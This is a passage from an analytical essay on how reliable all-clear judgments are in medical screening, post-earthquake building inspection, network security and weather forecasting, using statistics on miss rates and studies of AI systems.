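3. For each possible cut-off, count how many of the n dangerous cases score below it. The system would have cleared these, so call their number m.
4. Use the highest cut-off at which (m + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than α.

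With 999 dangerous cases and a target of 1 percent, the system may clear up to 9 of them, because (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 1 percent. With 99 cases, it must not clear any of them. With fewer than 99, no cut-off qualifies, so the system cannot clear anything. A target of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 dangerous cases.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next dangerous case, which the method conservatively counts as a miss. The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning the order of the cases carries no information. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of missing it equals the miss rate across all of them.

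The same reasoning applies to the mammography program that cleared 290 exams without missing a cancer. Its cut-off was just below the lowest score among 400 cancers. The chance that the next cancer from the same source would score lower than all 400 is about 1 in 401, or 0.25 percent, rather than the zero implied by a "100 percent" safety level. Kim and colleagues suggest using conformal risk control to set the cut-offs in future.

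The guarantee is an average, so it doesn't give the risk for a particular patient or building, and a subgroup can do much worse than the rest. A 1 percent miss rate could mean 0.5 percent for nine-tenths of the dangerous cases and 5.5 percent for the other tenth. A developer can calibrate each group separately, but each group then needs its own 99 dangerous cases to reach a 1 percent target. If conditions change after calibration, new cases no longer come from the same source as the calibration cases, and the basic guarantee no longer holds.

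The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a program that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing no more than 10 percent of each polyp's area on average. They split the images at random 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. The average miss rate was 9.87 percent, which is within the target. But the rate had a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across the splits, so it must have exceeded 10 percent in many of them. A hospital has only one calibration set and can't tell whether that set will lead to a miss rate above the target.

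The method works for the miss rate because a stricter cut-off can never add a miss. However, a stricter cut-off can raise the false omission rate. Suppose a system clears 1,000 cases, 2 of them dangerous, for a rate of 0.2 percent. If a stricter cut-off leaves 100 cleared cases, one of them dangerous, the rate rises to 1 percent. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) warns that the original method can fail "arbitrarily badly" when a stricter setting can increase the loss. It offers guarantees that depend on how much the result changes when one case enters or leaves the calibration data.

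*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that with m possible cut-offs and n calibration cases, the risk exceeds the target in the worst case by an amount on the order of √(log m / n). For 100 cut-offs and 10,000 cases, that is about 2 percentage points, before multiplying by a constant. The paper derives tighter bounds under further assumptions. But for someone who wants no more than 1 false all-clear in 1,000, a margin of 2 percentage points is about 20 times the target, so this bound offers little assurance.

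### What happens to the deferred cases

Critics say that deferral can overwhelm the people who receive the cases. The Dutch program deferred 62 percent of exams, which still left radiologists with less work than before, because they used to read every exam. Where nobody currently checks most cases, as with network traffic, deferring the same share would create a large new workload.

In Chow's rule, overloading the reviewer raises A. If a backlog raised A from 10 to 50 in the example above, the system would clear cases with a risk below 0.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent, and warn above 50 percent instead of 90 percent. The queue would get shorter, but partly because the system was clearing people at up to five times the previous risk. SA-ROC at least makes that choice visible. A hospital can set how many cases its staff can review and how reliable the warnings must be, then see how reliable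 the program's all-clears would be. If they aren't reliable enough, the hospital needs more reviewers or a better program.

The deferred cases are also often the hardest. Kim and colleagues found that radiologists, like the programs, struggled with exams in the gray zone. In the Córdoba trial, radiologists also missed some cancers in exams the program had passed on to them. A reviewer's usual miss rate may therefore be too low an estimate for deferred cases.

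This can greatly change the best policy. Suppose the cost of 10 covers only the reviewer's time and the delay, and the reviewer misses one in five dangerous cases but never raises a false alarm. Deferring then costs 10 + 2,000p on average, because a fifth of the dangerous cases lead to the full loss of 10,000.

| | Reviewer who makes no mistakes | Reviewer who misses one danger in five |
|---|---|---|
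| Clear if the risk is below | 0.1 percent | 0.125 percent |
| Warn if the risk is above | 90 percent | 4.3 percent |

The clearance threshold barely changes, but the risk at which the system should warn falls from 90 percent to 4.3 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, sending the case to this reviewer has an expected loss of 1,010, compared with 50 for warning immediately. When reviewers are fallible, the system should defer only low-risk cases and should not let a single person overrule it on cases that look dangerous.

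Developers also can't use separate tests of the AI and the reviewers to predict how well the two will perform together. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) used mammography data to project how radiologists would perform if an AI program cleared the lowest-scoring mammograms and flagged the highest-scoring ones. Calculations that assumed the program's scores were independent of the radiologists' did not match the data. The paper also shows that when the AI is much better than the radiologists, the two together can perform better than radiologists alone but no better than the AI alone. In that situation, passing cases to people may make the all-clears less accurate.

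Supporters can reply that someone has to judge the hard cases under any arrangement, and that a reviewer with fewer easy cases has more time for the hard ones. The reviewer can also gather new evidence, which can settle a case that neither the AI nor a person could judge from the original image. For example, a doctor can order an ultrasound, and a forecaster can wait ten minutes for more data.

### Confident mistakes

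Passing uncertain cases to people cannot catch errors the system makes with confidence. In the Dutch study, a 52-year-old woman had breast calcifications that turned out to be an early, non-invasive cancer. One of the two radiologists had rated her exam suspicious, and she was recalled after a further review. The program rated her low-risk with high certainty, so under the hybrid strategy no radiologist would have seen the exam. RSNA describes this as the only cancer found in screening that the program would have missed in this way.

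Verboom said that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the probability of cancer is not always a good guide to certainty. Her group therefore measured uncertainty separately. Even on the exams where the program was certain, its sensitivity was 85.4 percent, slightly below the two radiologists' 88.9 percent, so it still missed about one in seven cancers. The program was also more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so fewer of them would have received a result from AI alone.

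Another safeguard is to check whether a system's data include similar conditions, however confident the system is. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes a method for mapping the conditions the data cover, such as combinations of altitude and speed for an aircraft system. A simple boundary around all the data can enclose gaps, so a system might count as safe in conditions that nobody has tested. The proposed method follows the data points more closely and leaves out most of the gaps. It can also alert operators as conditions approach the edge of the map.

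This would help when the weather, scanner or type of building is unfamiliar. It would not have helped the woman in the Dutch study if her exam looked like thousands of harmless ones, because a system can be confident in familiar conditions and still miss a danger that closely resembles a safe case.

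## What a search that finds nothing shows about buildings and computer networks

A search can find nothing because there is no danger or because the searcher missed it. How much the result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to find the danger if it existed. An official who cancels the hazard designation of a suspected minefield after a drone survey finds nothing usually doesn't know that likelihood. People who rely on a clean report about a building or a computer network often don't know it either.

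### The risk left after an empty search

Let p be the probability of danger before the search, and d the probability that the search finds the danger if it is there. The danger is present and missed with probability p(1 − d). The search also comes back empty when there is no danger, which has probability 1 − p if we assume that it never raises a false alarm. Together these add up to 1 − pd, so the probability that an empty search has missed a danger is

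p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

This is also called the false omission rate. If a search raises false alarms, it clears fewer safe cases, so the rate is somewhat higher.

Suppose an earthquake has left 5 percent of 10,000 buildings dangerous, and inspectors recognise 90 percent of dangerous damage when they can see it. If they can see every structure in full, they find 450 of the 500 dangerous buildings and pass the other 50. About 0.5 percent of the 9,550 buildings they pass are therefore dangerous.

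Now suppose that plaster, ceilings and locked rooms hide 40 percent of each structure, and that the damage is equally likely to be anywhere. The chance of finding it falls to 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent. The inspectors pass 230 dangerous buildings, and the remaining risk is about 2.4 percent. Even if they recognised all the damage in the visible 60 percent, the risk would only fall to 2.1 percent.

A second search is worth far more if it looks somewhere new.

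| Searches | Chance of finding the damage | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| One search of the visible 60 percent | 54 percent | 2.4 percent |
| A second search of the same 60 percent | 59 percent | 2.1 percent |
| A second search of a fresh 60 percent, chosen at random | 79 percent | 1.1 percent |
| A second search of the hidden 40 percent | 90 percent | 0.5 percent |

Inspectors could search the same 60 percent a hundred times without getting the risk below 2.1 percent. An engineer who reviews photographs that an AI system has already passed faces the same limit, because the photographs don't show what is behind the plaster. Two AI systems trained on the same pictures may also both miss other things, including damage that is plainly visible.

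### What a green placard promises

In 1989 the Applied Technology Council, an American engineering organisation, published ATC-20, the best-known procedure for giving buildings an all-clear. According to the council's *ATC-20 Building Safety Evaluation Forms and Placards*, volunteer engineers and building inspectors post a green placard on a building that appears safe, a yellow one to limit entry and a red one if the building is unsafe.

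California's green placard, Cal OES's *Inspected*, permits people to occupy a building because the inspector found "no apparent structural hazard". The inspector ticks a box to show whether anyone went inside. The placard also warns that aftershocks since the inspection may have increased the damage and the risk. A green placard therefore means that one team found no apparent structural hazard at one time, not that the building is undamaged or will survive another earthquake.

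*Post-quake Inspections Mislead Building Occupants in Christchurch* (Earthquake Engineering Research Institute, 2018) reports that inspectors in Christchurch, New Zealand, used the Californian method after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in September 2010. An official told the Associated Press that members of the public had taken a green tag to mean that a building was safe from future earthquakes (Claims Journal, 2011). Inspectors gave a green tag to the Pyne Gould building without going inside. Time stamps suggest that they may have spent as little as two minutes there, and their summary was "OK". Eighteen people died in the building in another earthquake the following February.

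The six-storey Canterbury Television (CTV) building was checked three times. It got its first green sticker after a check of the outside only, and a team led by a council building inspector later checked it again, according to the broadcaster RNZ. A structural engineer also assessed it and recommended a further inspection of a major structural wall, but nobody carried it out, RNZ reported from the royal commission's hearings. After an aftershock on Boxing Day, the property manager tried to get the engineering firm back, but it was closed for the holidays. On 22 February 2011, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought the building down and killed 115 people, about 60 percent of the city's dead that day, according to Cheersmith's *CTV Building*. One of the inspectors who had cleared the building later said it should never have had a green sticker, according to RNZ's *Commission hears CTV should never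 have been green stickered* (2012).

The royal commission concluded that the CTV building's design had been deficient from the start. A rapid check looks for damage from the last earthquake, so it could have correctly found the building undamaged and still missed this danger. Repeating the same check would have added little, for the reason in the table above, while the further inspection the engineer wanted would at least have covered something new.

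An all-clear also becomes less reliable over time. Suppose a full inspection lowers the estimated chance that a building is dangerous from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and each week brings a 1 percent chance of an aftershock that makes a sound building dangerous. After four weeks the risk is about 4.4 percent, almost as high as before the inspection. Aftershocks usually become less frequent, so the real increase would slow down, but most of the benefit of a careful inspection can be gone within a month.

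In 2014, New Zealand replaced its green placards with white ones in response to the royal commission's recommendations, according to the *Post Disaster Building Management Guidance Release* (2014). New wording from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) took effect in November 2023. MBIE's *Rapid building assessment placards and forms* (2023) describes the check as a brief visual inspection for immediate public safety, and the new white placard tells the owner to organise a detailed inspection.

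### How often AI passes a badly damaged building

People have good reason to want faster inspections. After the 2017 earthquake, engineers took about three weeks to finish inspecting buildings in Mexico City, while thousands of people had no access to their homes (Singh, Hoskere and Milillo, 2024, *Multiclass Post-Earthquake Building Assessment Integrating High-Resolution Optical and SAR Satellite Imagery*). In Türkiye in 2023, the first assessments took more than a month.

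Many developers of AI systems for assessing building damage report overall accuracy first, which is a poor guide to whether an all-clear is reliable. *Interpretable AutoML for Post-Earthquake RC Building Damage* (Hariri Ardebili and Sattar, 2026) reports 85 percent accuracy in sorting concrete buildings in Türkiye into light, moderate and severe damage, based on a survey of more than 240 buildings. Accuracy was above 95 percent on the simpler task of identifying critical damage. *Vision-based Deep Learning Approaches for Post-Earthquake Building Damage Assessment* (Saquella, 2025) reports 88 percent accuracy across four levels of damage in a curated set of photographs. But a system can score high by being right only about the safer buildings, so anyone who wants to rely on an all-clear needs to know how the system graded the most badly damaged ones.

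*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) gives enough detail to work this out for one system. The system uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model that reads images and text. The model first describes the damage in photographs of a building, then receives similar past cases and the ATC-20 rules and chooses a placard. Zhou tested it on 65 buildings. The totals for each colour and the share of each that the model got right are enough to calculate the number in every cell.

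| Correct placard | AI chose green | AI chose yellow | AI chose red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (17 buildings) | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Yellow (11 buildings) | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Red (37 buildings) | 16 | 11 | 10 |

Every building the model gave a red placard was unsafe, but it missed 27 of the 37 unsafe buildings and put green placards on 16 of them. Those 16 made up 46 percent of its 35 green placards. Since 57 percent of all the test buildings were unsafe, a green placard was very weak evidence of safety.

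The model missed unsafe buildings partly because it saw too little. When Zhou replaced its descriptions with correct ones, it recognised 62 percent of the unsafe buildings instead of 27 percent. The other reason was that it tended not to choose red, even when it had the right facts. To change that, Zhou measured how the model's internal activity differed between frightening and neutral scenes, and added that difference to its activity while it assessed buildings. The model then recognised 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings, but it also put red placards on 10 of the 28 others. A standard measure of its ability to tell the two groups apart fell from 1.52 to 1.03.

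The trade-off may still be worthwhile for an all-clear. In a district where 5 percent of buildings were unsafe, a building without a red placard would have a 3.7 percent chance of being unsafe under the original settings and a 2.0 percent chance under the new ones. However, under the new settings, more than a third of the buildings that didn't need a red placard would get one.

Zhou tested the model on only 65 buildings and did not train it for the task, so these figures are weak evidence of what a larger or specially trained system could do. The original system that Zhou reconstructed was trained for the task, and its developers report 66 percent accuracy, compared with 40 percent for the reconstruction.

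*From Localized Collapse to City-Wide Impact* (Ein Larouzi and Fahjan, 2026) covers many more buildings, using field surveys of about 40,000 around Kahramanmaraş, near the centre of the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye. Its models used each building's age, height and location, the ground type and the estimated shaking. In a "traffic light" version with three grades, the models rated about 10 percent of unsafe masonry buildings as safe, and a slightly smaller share of unsafe concrete ones.

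| System | Worst damage graded correctly | Worst damage graded safe or undamaged |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, photographs | 27 percent | 43 percent |
| Ein Larouzi and Fahjan, masonry | 65 percent | about 10 percent |
| Ein Larouzi and Fahjan, concrete | 57 percent | under 10 percent |

Ein Larouzi and Fahjan consider the models' confusion of safe and unsafe buildings low enough for emergency use. Based on their figures, roughly 6 percent of the masonry buildings that the models called safe were severely damaged, as were up to about 4 percent of the concrete ones. Among all the buildings, the shares were 25 and 17 percent. A building rated safe was therefore about a quarter as likely to be severely damaged as an average building of its type. That is useful for deciding where to send engineers first, but the remaining risk is far too high for people to move back in.

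The models did worse when Ein Larouzi and Fahjan used four damage grades. They rated about 25 percent of severely damaged masonry buildings and 30 percent of severely damaged concrete ones as having low damage. Moderately damaged buildings need further assessment before anyone moves back in, but the models recognised only 4 percent of the masonry ones and 10 percent of the concrete ones. Engineers often disagree about the middle grades, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the survey.

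These models estimate p in the formula, the chance that a building of this kind in this place is dangerous, without camera or sensor data on the individual building. Someone still has to search the building, but a family whose house gets a "safe" rating could easily assume that this has already happened.

Checking images taken from above is a search, but it covers only part of the building. *Damage-TriageFormer* (2026) grades buildings from a single image taken after a hurricane or wildfire. Of the totally damaged roofs, it graded 55 percent correctly and classed 24 percent as undamaged. Singh and colleagues combined satellite photographs with radar data and the strength of the shaking, and graded 76.7 percent of buildings in Kahramanmaraş correctly on a five-point scale. Most errors were off by one grade, but 0.8 percent of them, about 19 buildings in the test set, were off by four, meaning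 the model took a collapsed building for an undamaged one or the reverse.

*Deep learning-based automated damage detection in concrete structures* (2025) describes a system that grades damage from close-up photographs of concrete. On images from a 2017 earthquake in Pohang, South Korea, it graded 73.7 percent correctly and 92.8 percent to within one grade. The final step that had raised its accuracy on the Pohang images brought no significant gain on images from Mexico City. The system was weakest on slight and medium damage, where an inspector would also find the decision hardest.

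*Effectiveness of Generative AI for Post-Earthquake Damage Assessment* (2024) was an early test of whether general-purpose chatbots could grade earthquake damage in photographs. Four models graded photographs from a European manual, with accuracy ranging from 29 to 64 percent for masonry and from 38 to 75 percent for concrete. Two of them got every grade right when they were given the manual, because it contained the same photographs with the answers. Those models are long out of date, but their perfect scores still show why a test can be misleading if a system may have seen the answers.

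### Intruders who hide

A crack in a wall doesn't move to avoid an inspector, but an intruder in a computer network can learn what the defenders look for and avoid it. A scanner's success against ordinary malicious software may therefore be weak evidence that it would detect a skilled opponent.

Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that a network contains common malware and a 1 percent chance that it contains a skilled intruder. A scanner detects the malware 95 percent of the time and the intruder 10 percent of the time. If a scan finds nothing, the total risk falls from 5 percent to about 1.1 percent, but the skilled intruder accounts for more than four-fifths of the remaining risk. The chance of a skilled intruder has fallen only from 1 percent to 0.94 percent, so an operator who mainly fears that threat has learned almost nothing.

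In June 2017 the safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut the plant down. Such a system is separate from the ordinary controls and stops the process when conditions become dangerous. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that people mistook the cause for a mechanical glitch. The plant restarted, and in August the safety system stopped it again. This time the owners called in investigators, who found malicious software, now called Triton, aimed at safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. According to the magazine, the intruders were in the company's office network as early as 2014, and the attack could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

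In 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators designed the Triton malware to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, and that the malware caused a fault in the safety system that set off both shutdowns.

Restarting the plant after the first shutdown amounted to an all-clear. Even a careful check for worn or broken parts may have almost no chance of finding an intruder. In that case d is close to zero, and the probability of an intrusion barely changes when the check finds nothing. An unexplained shutdown of a safety system should also have raised that probability. A plausible mechanical explanation made further searching seem unnecessary, and people worked at the plant for about two more months while its last line of defence was compromised.

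AI tools now search software for flaws that let intruders in, and developers may wrongly take an empty result to mean that the code has none. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan described giving OpenAI's o3 model 100 attempts at a section of the Linux operating system with a known flaw. The model found the flaw in 8 attempts and concluded in 66 that there was none. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never found it in 100 attempts.

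Repeating a search helps when the model can sometimes find the flaw. If o3's attempts were independent, 30 of them would have about a 92 percent chance of finding the flaw at least once, because each miss was partly bad luck. Another 30 attempts by the older model would probably add nothing, because it seems to have been unable to find that flaw. Someone who sees only a run of clean reports can't tell which kind of model produced them. Repetition also produces more false alarms, since o3 reported flaws that didn't exist about three times as often as it found the real one.

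Developers can measure d by planting flaws and counting how many a tool finds. The US defence research agency DARPA did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025. The seven finalists' systems together found 86 percent of the planted flaws, up from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. If a program had an even chance of containing a serious flaw of that kind, and all seven systems searched it and found nothing, the chance of a flaw would still be about 12 percent. It would be at least as high if only one system had searched. Newer tools should do better, but this method only measures how well they find the kinds of flaw that the organisers thought to plant.

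### What an all-clear should state

New Zealand's white placard is a good starting point because the inspector has to record some of the limits of the search. MBIE's *Can Be Used* (2023) covers most of what a reader needs, though parts of it are vague. An AI system could be more exact, since it can log which images it received and when.

| | White placard | What an AI system should add |
|---|---|---|
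| The danger | "Significant hazards" | The specific danger, such as collapse of the frame |
| Parts examined | Exterior only, or exterior and interior | The share of the structure visible in its images |
| Quality of the search | A "rapid" visual assessment | The share of such damage it found in realistic tests |
| Parts not examined | Utilities, ceilings, windows and fittings | The particular walls, rooms and foundations it could not see |
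| How long it holds | Date and time of the check | A time at which it expires |
| What revokes it | A caution about future events | A stated level of shaking, or new cracks |

For the building in the earlier example, the all-clear might read: "We found no damage likely to cause collapse at 2 p.m. on 3 May. The images covered 60 percent of the frame, and in tests we found 90 percent of such damage where it was visible. We did not examine the foundations, the stairwell or the gas supply. This result expires on 10 May, or after any strong aftershock." A reader who knows that about 5 percent of buildings in the district are dangerous can calculate that the remaining risk is about 2.4 percent, then compare it with a clearance threshold. Most residents won't do that calculation, so the system should also state the remaining risk and the base rate it assumed.

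A useful all-clear report for a computer network would cover the same kinds of information as one for a building. It would name the kinds of intrusion the tool looked for, the devices it could not reach, and how often it detected skilled testers who were trying to hide. The all-clear would no longer be valid after new software was installed or an unexplained shutdown occurred. Demining certificates already work partly this way, since they cover a mapped area to a stated depth.

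A city can have many aftershocks after a large earthquake, and if each one cancelled every all-clear placard, nobody could live or work there. The level of shaking that revokes an all-clear has to reflect the strength of the building and the harm done by leaving it empty, just as the clearance threshold does. If its placard had carried such a limit, the CTV building might have lost its all-clear on Boxing Day, and its tenants would have had to stay out until the engineers came back from their holidays.

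## Whether a low rate of false all-clears can be shown in advance and will last

An all-clear should state how often the system that issued it misses the danger, and someone has to measure that rate before people rely on the system. Good systems rarely miss, so measuring the rate takes many test cases. The measured rate holds only while the system is used on the same kinds of cases it was tested on.

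### How many clearances a test needs

Suppose that a fraction r of a system's all-clears are false, and that testers pick n of its clearances at random and find out whether each case was really safe. The chance that they find no misses is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is high enough to push that chance below 5 percent, a clean result would be surprising, so testers who get one can rule out such a rate with 95 percent confidence. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives approximately

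r = 3/n

If testers check 100 all-clears and find none false, the true rate of false all-clears could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of cases checked. To show at the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 all-clears are false, testers need to check about 30,000 and find none false. If they find one false all-clear, they need to check about 47,000 in total, and if they find two, about 63,000.

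Even a system that meets the limit can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only about a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 clearances without a miss.

The rule also works for sensitivity, but only dangerous cases count. To show that a system misses fewer than 1 percent of dangers, testers need about 300 dangerous cases, and the system must catch all of them. If 1 percent of cases are dangerous, testers have to go through about 30,000 to find that many. Conformal risk control could work with as few as 99 dangerous cases because it only guarantees the miss rate on average.

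The checks have to be independent too. A set of 30,000 photographs of 300 buildings is closer to 300 checks than to 30,000.

People would struggle to pass the same test, since few building inspectors will ever issue 30,000 clearances. The parity standard is easier to meet because the AI system only has to match people. This strengthens the third view in breast screening, where two radiologists miss about a quarter of cancers and researchers can count both their misses and the AI system's. It strengthens that view much less in screening luggage for bombs, where the human miss rate is secret or unknown.

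### Misses that nobody looks for

Checking a clearance costs money, so testers often skip it. A flagged scan leads to a biopsy and a flagged bag to a hand search, and either will show whether the alarm was right, but a cleared patient goes home without a biopsy.

Suppose a system flags 80 of 100 dangerous cases and clears the other 20. Staff investigate every flagged case but only a tenth of the cleared ones. They find about 82 dangers, 80 of which the system had flagged, and conclude that its sensitivity is 98 percent when it is 80 percent. They can correct the figure by counting each miss ten times if they chose the tenth at random, but not if they looked only at cleared cases that seemed suspicious, because then they don't know how many misses are among the rest.

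A silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but nobody sees or acts on its output, avoids part of this problem. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran one for 12 months at five National Health Service hospital sites in the UK. A commercial program assessed 63,083 chest X-rays and classified 12,422 as normal. Radiologists reported on the X-rays as usual, and experts reviewed cases where the program and the report disagreed. They found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly subtle or overlapping lesions.

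The trial's published miss rate is 0.05 percent. Its negative predictive value is 94 percent, which means 6 percent of the all-clears were wrong in some way. A third figure, 0.25 percent, follows from the same counts, and all three are correct.

| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 31 significant misses among 63,083 X-rays | 0.05 percent (1 in 2,035) | How often would a hospital that used the program on everyone have a significant miss? |
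| 31 significant misses among 12,422 cleared X-rays | 0.25 percent (1 in 401) | How likely is a cleared patient to have a significant abnormality? |
| About 750 abnormal X-rays among 12,422 cleared | 6 percent (1 in 17) | How likely is a cleared patient to have any abnormality at all? |

The first figure can make a bad program look good, because a program that cleared only 31 of the 63,083 X-rays, and was wrong every time, would also have a miss rate of 0.05 percent. The third figure is probably too high, because the researchers excluded 412 cases in which software had mislabelled the radiologists' reports.

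A patient told that their X-ray is normal needs the second figure. It is based on only 31 misses, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.35 percent. That would be acceptable to someone with a clearance threshold of 1 percent but not to someone with a threshold of 0.1 percent, which supports the second view's case for giving people the number.

The rate could also be higher, because the experts reviewed only disagreements, not the roughly 11,670 X-rays that the program and the radiologists agreed were normal. Subtle lesions are hard for radiologists to detect too. If radiologists caught only half of the significant abnormalities that the program missed, the program missed 62 in total, a rate of 0.5 percent. The evidence from the cleared mammograms in Córdoba has the same weakness. A second reading of 1,000 of the agreed-normal X-rays would help,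 but even if it found no misses, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 35 more among the 11,670.

### From a safety target to a miss rate

The acceptable miss rate depends on what else could prevent an accident after a miss. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works out this rate for a proposed system that uses a camera to spot "No Entry" signs while an aircraft is taxiing and warns the pilots if they approach one.

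Aviation safety analysis starts with how much harm a failure would cause. The worse the harm, the less often the failure is allowed to happen. Here a failed alert counts as "minor", so it is allowed at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Analysts divide that allowance among the parts of the system that could fail. The image classifier and the software that combines its results are together allowed to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

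The classifier gets more than one chance at each sign. The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and confirms the sign if the classifier detects it in at least 6. It therefore misses the sign only if the classifier fails on 7 or more. If each image has the same chance p of a miss, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign is the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of

(number of ways to choose i images out of 12) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

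| Miss rate per image | Chance of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1 in 2 million |
| 10 percent | 1 in 20,000 |
| 12.4 percent | 1 in 5,000 (the target) |
| 20 percent | 1 in 256 |

Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent, which leaves some margin. A classifier that fails on one image in ten would be good enough for a braking system that may miss only one sign in 5,000, because the system has 12 chances to find each sign. In the minefield example, a drone with a 95 percent detection rate was far too poor because it had to find all 20 mines.

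But the 12 images aren't independent, because they show the same sign in the same light a moment apart. Suppose glare makes 1 percent of signs unreadable in every image, and the classifier misses 9.1 percent of images of the other signs. Its overall miss rate per image is still 10 percent, but the system now misses about 1 sign in 100, which is 50 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated. He argues that assuming independence is acceptable when setting the requirement but not when checking that a finished system meets it, which requires tests on realistic sequences of images. Those tests matter because, as the glare example shows, a classifier could meet the requirement for single images while the system failed badly.

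He also calculates that it would take at least 26,393 independent images to measure the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. He calls this a pessimistic estimate, and other statistical methods might need fewer images. Testing whole approaches would avoid the assumption that images are independent. By the rule of three, about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign would show with 95 percent confidence that the system meets its target.

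The target can be lenient only because pilots are still supposed to look for the signs themselves. If they began to treat the system's silence as an all-clear, a missed sign could send the aircraft onto a road or the wrong taxiway, and the failure might no longer count as minor. The calculation therefore supports the first view, because it shows that a modest classifier can be safe enough as a backup to a person but would need a stricter target if the person stopped looking.

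### Weather that breaks records

Pai notes that the miss rate can change if the images the system receives in use drift away from those it was built for. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. Weather forecasting is a good place to study distribution shift because the climate is warming, forecasters can compare every forecast with what happened, and a forecast that shows nothing dangerous is an implied all-clear.

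Traditional weather forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI models instead learn patterns from decades of past weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested how well each kind forecasts weather more extreme than any in those decades.

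The study divided the world's land into small grid cells and found every time in 2018 and 2020 when a cell was hotter, colder or windier than it had ever been in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. The study then compared several AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

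Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. They also tended to be wrong about the same events, so agreement among several of them is weaker reassurance than it seems. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

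Zhang and Fischer's team mostly measured errors on occasions when a record occurred. A model that predicted a record every day would do well on such a test, because the test ignores false alarms. Zhang later co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which counts both missed records and false alarms. It covers 2022 and forecasts from 1 to 10 days ahead. We can use its error rates to calculate how many records each model missed, and how many it wrongly predicted, for every 100 that occurred.

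| | Heat: missed / false alarms | Cold: missed / false alarms | Wind: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47 / 99 | 49 / 43 | 62 / 62 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70 / 30 | 70 / 18 | 91 / 19 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73 / 11 | 65 / 10 | 90 / 5 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82 / 18 | 94 / 4 | 96 / 14 |

For heat, HRES missed 26 fewer records than Aurora but gave 88 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For cold and wind, the break-even ratio is about 2. People who need an all-clear usually consider a miss worse than a false alarm by much more than these ratios, so HRES is the better choice for them than these AI models if they use the forecasts without adjustment.

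They could also adjust the forecasts. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about which records would occur, although Pangu-Weather's contained the least. The models differed mainly in calibration. AI models like these learn to predict something close to the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. If Aurora predicts a temperature just below the record, a cautious user could treat that as a warning. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that after researchers recalibrated all the models in the same way, GraphCast and Fuxi were the most informative about extremes in most settings. This supports the second view's case for calibrated probabilities over yes-or-no answers.

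### Newer models that give probabilities

The AI models in those comparisons give a single forecast. Newer models produce an ensemble of perhaps 50 different forecasts, and the share that show a record is used as the probability of a record. The strongest all-clear an ensemble can give is that none of its forecasts reaches the record.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues counted how often that all-clear would have been false for heat in 2022 (*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, 2026). Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for Google's WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share to 9 to 16 percent, but the corrected ensemble still did worse than the AI ensembles on broader measures of skill.

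Those figures come from comparing the forecasts with the European Centre's own estimate of the weather across the grid. When Wessel and colleagues used readings from 5,778 weather stations instead, 50 to 52 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, still fewer than the 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based ensemble. A single station can be hotter than the grid cell around it, which may explain part of the increase. But people near those stations would still have received a false all-clear from the AI ensembles for about half of the records.

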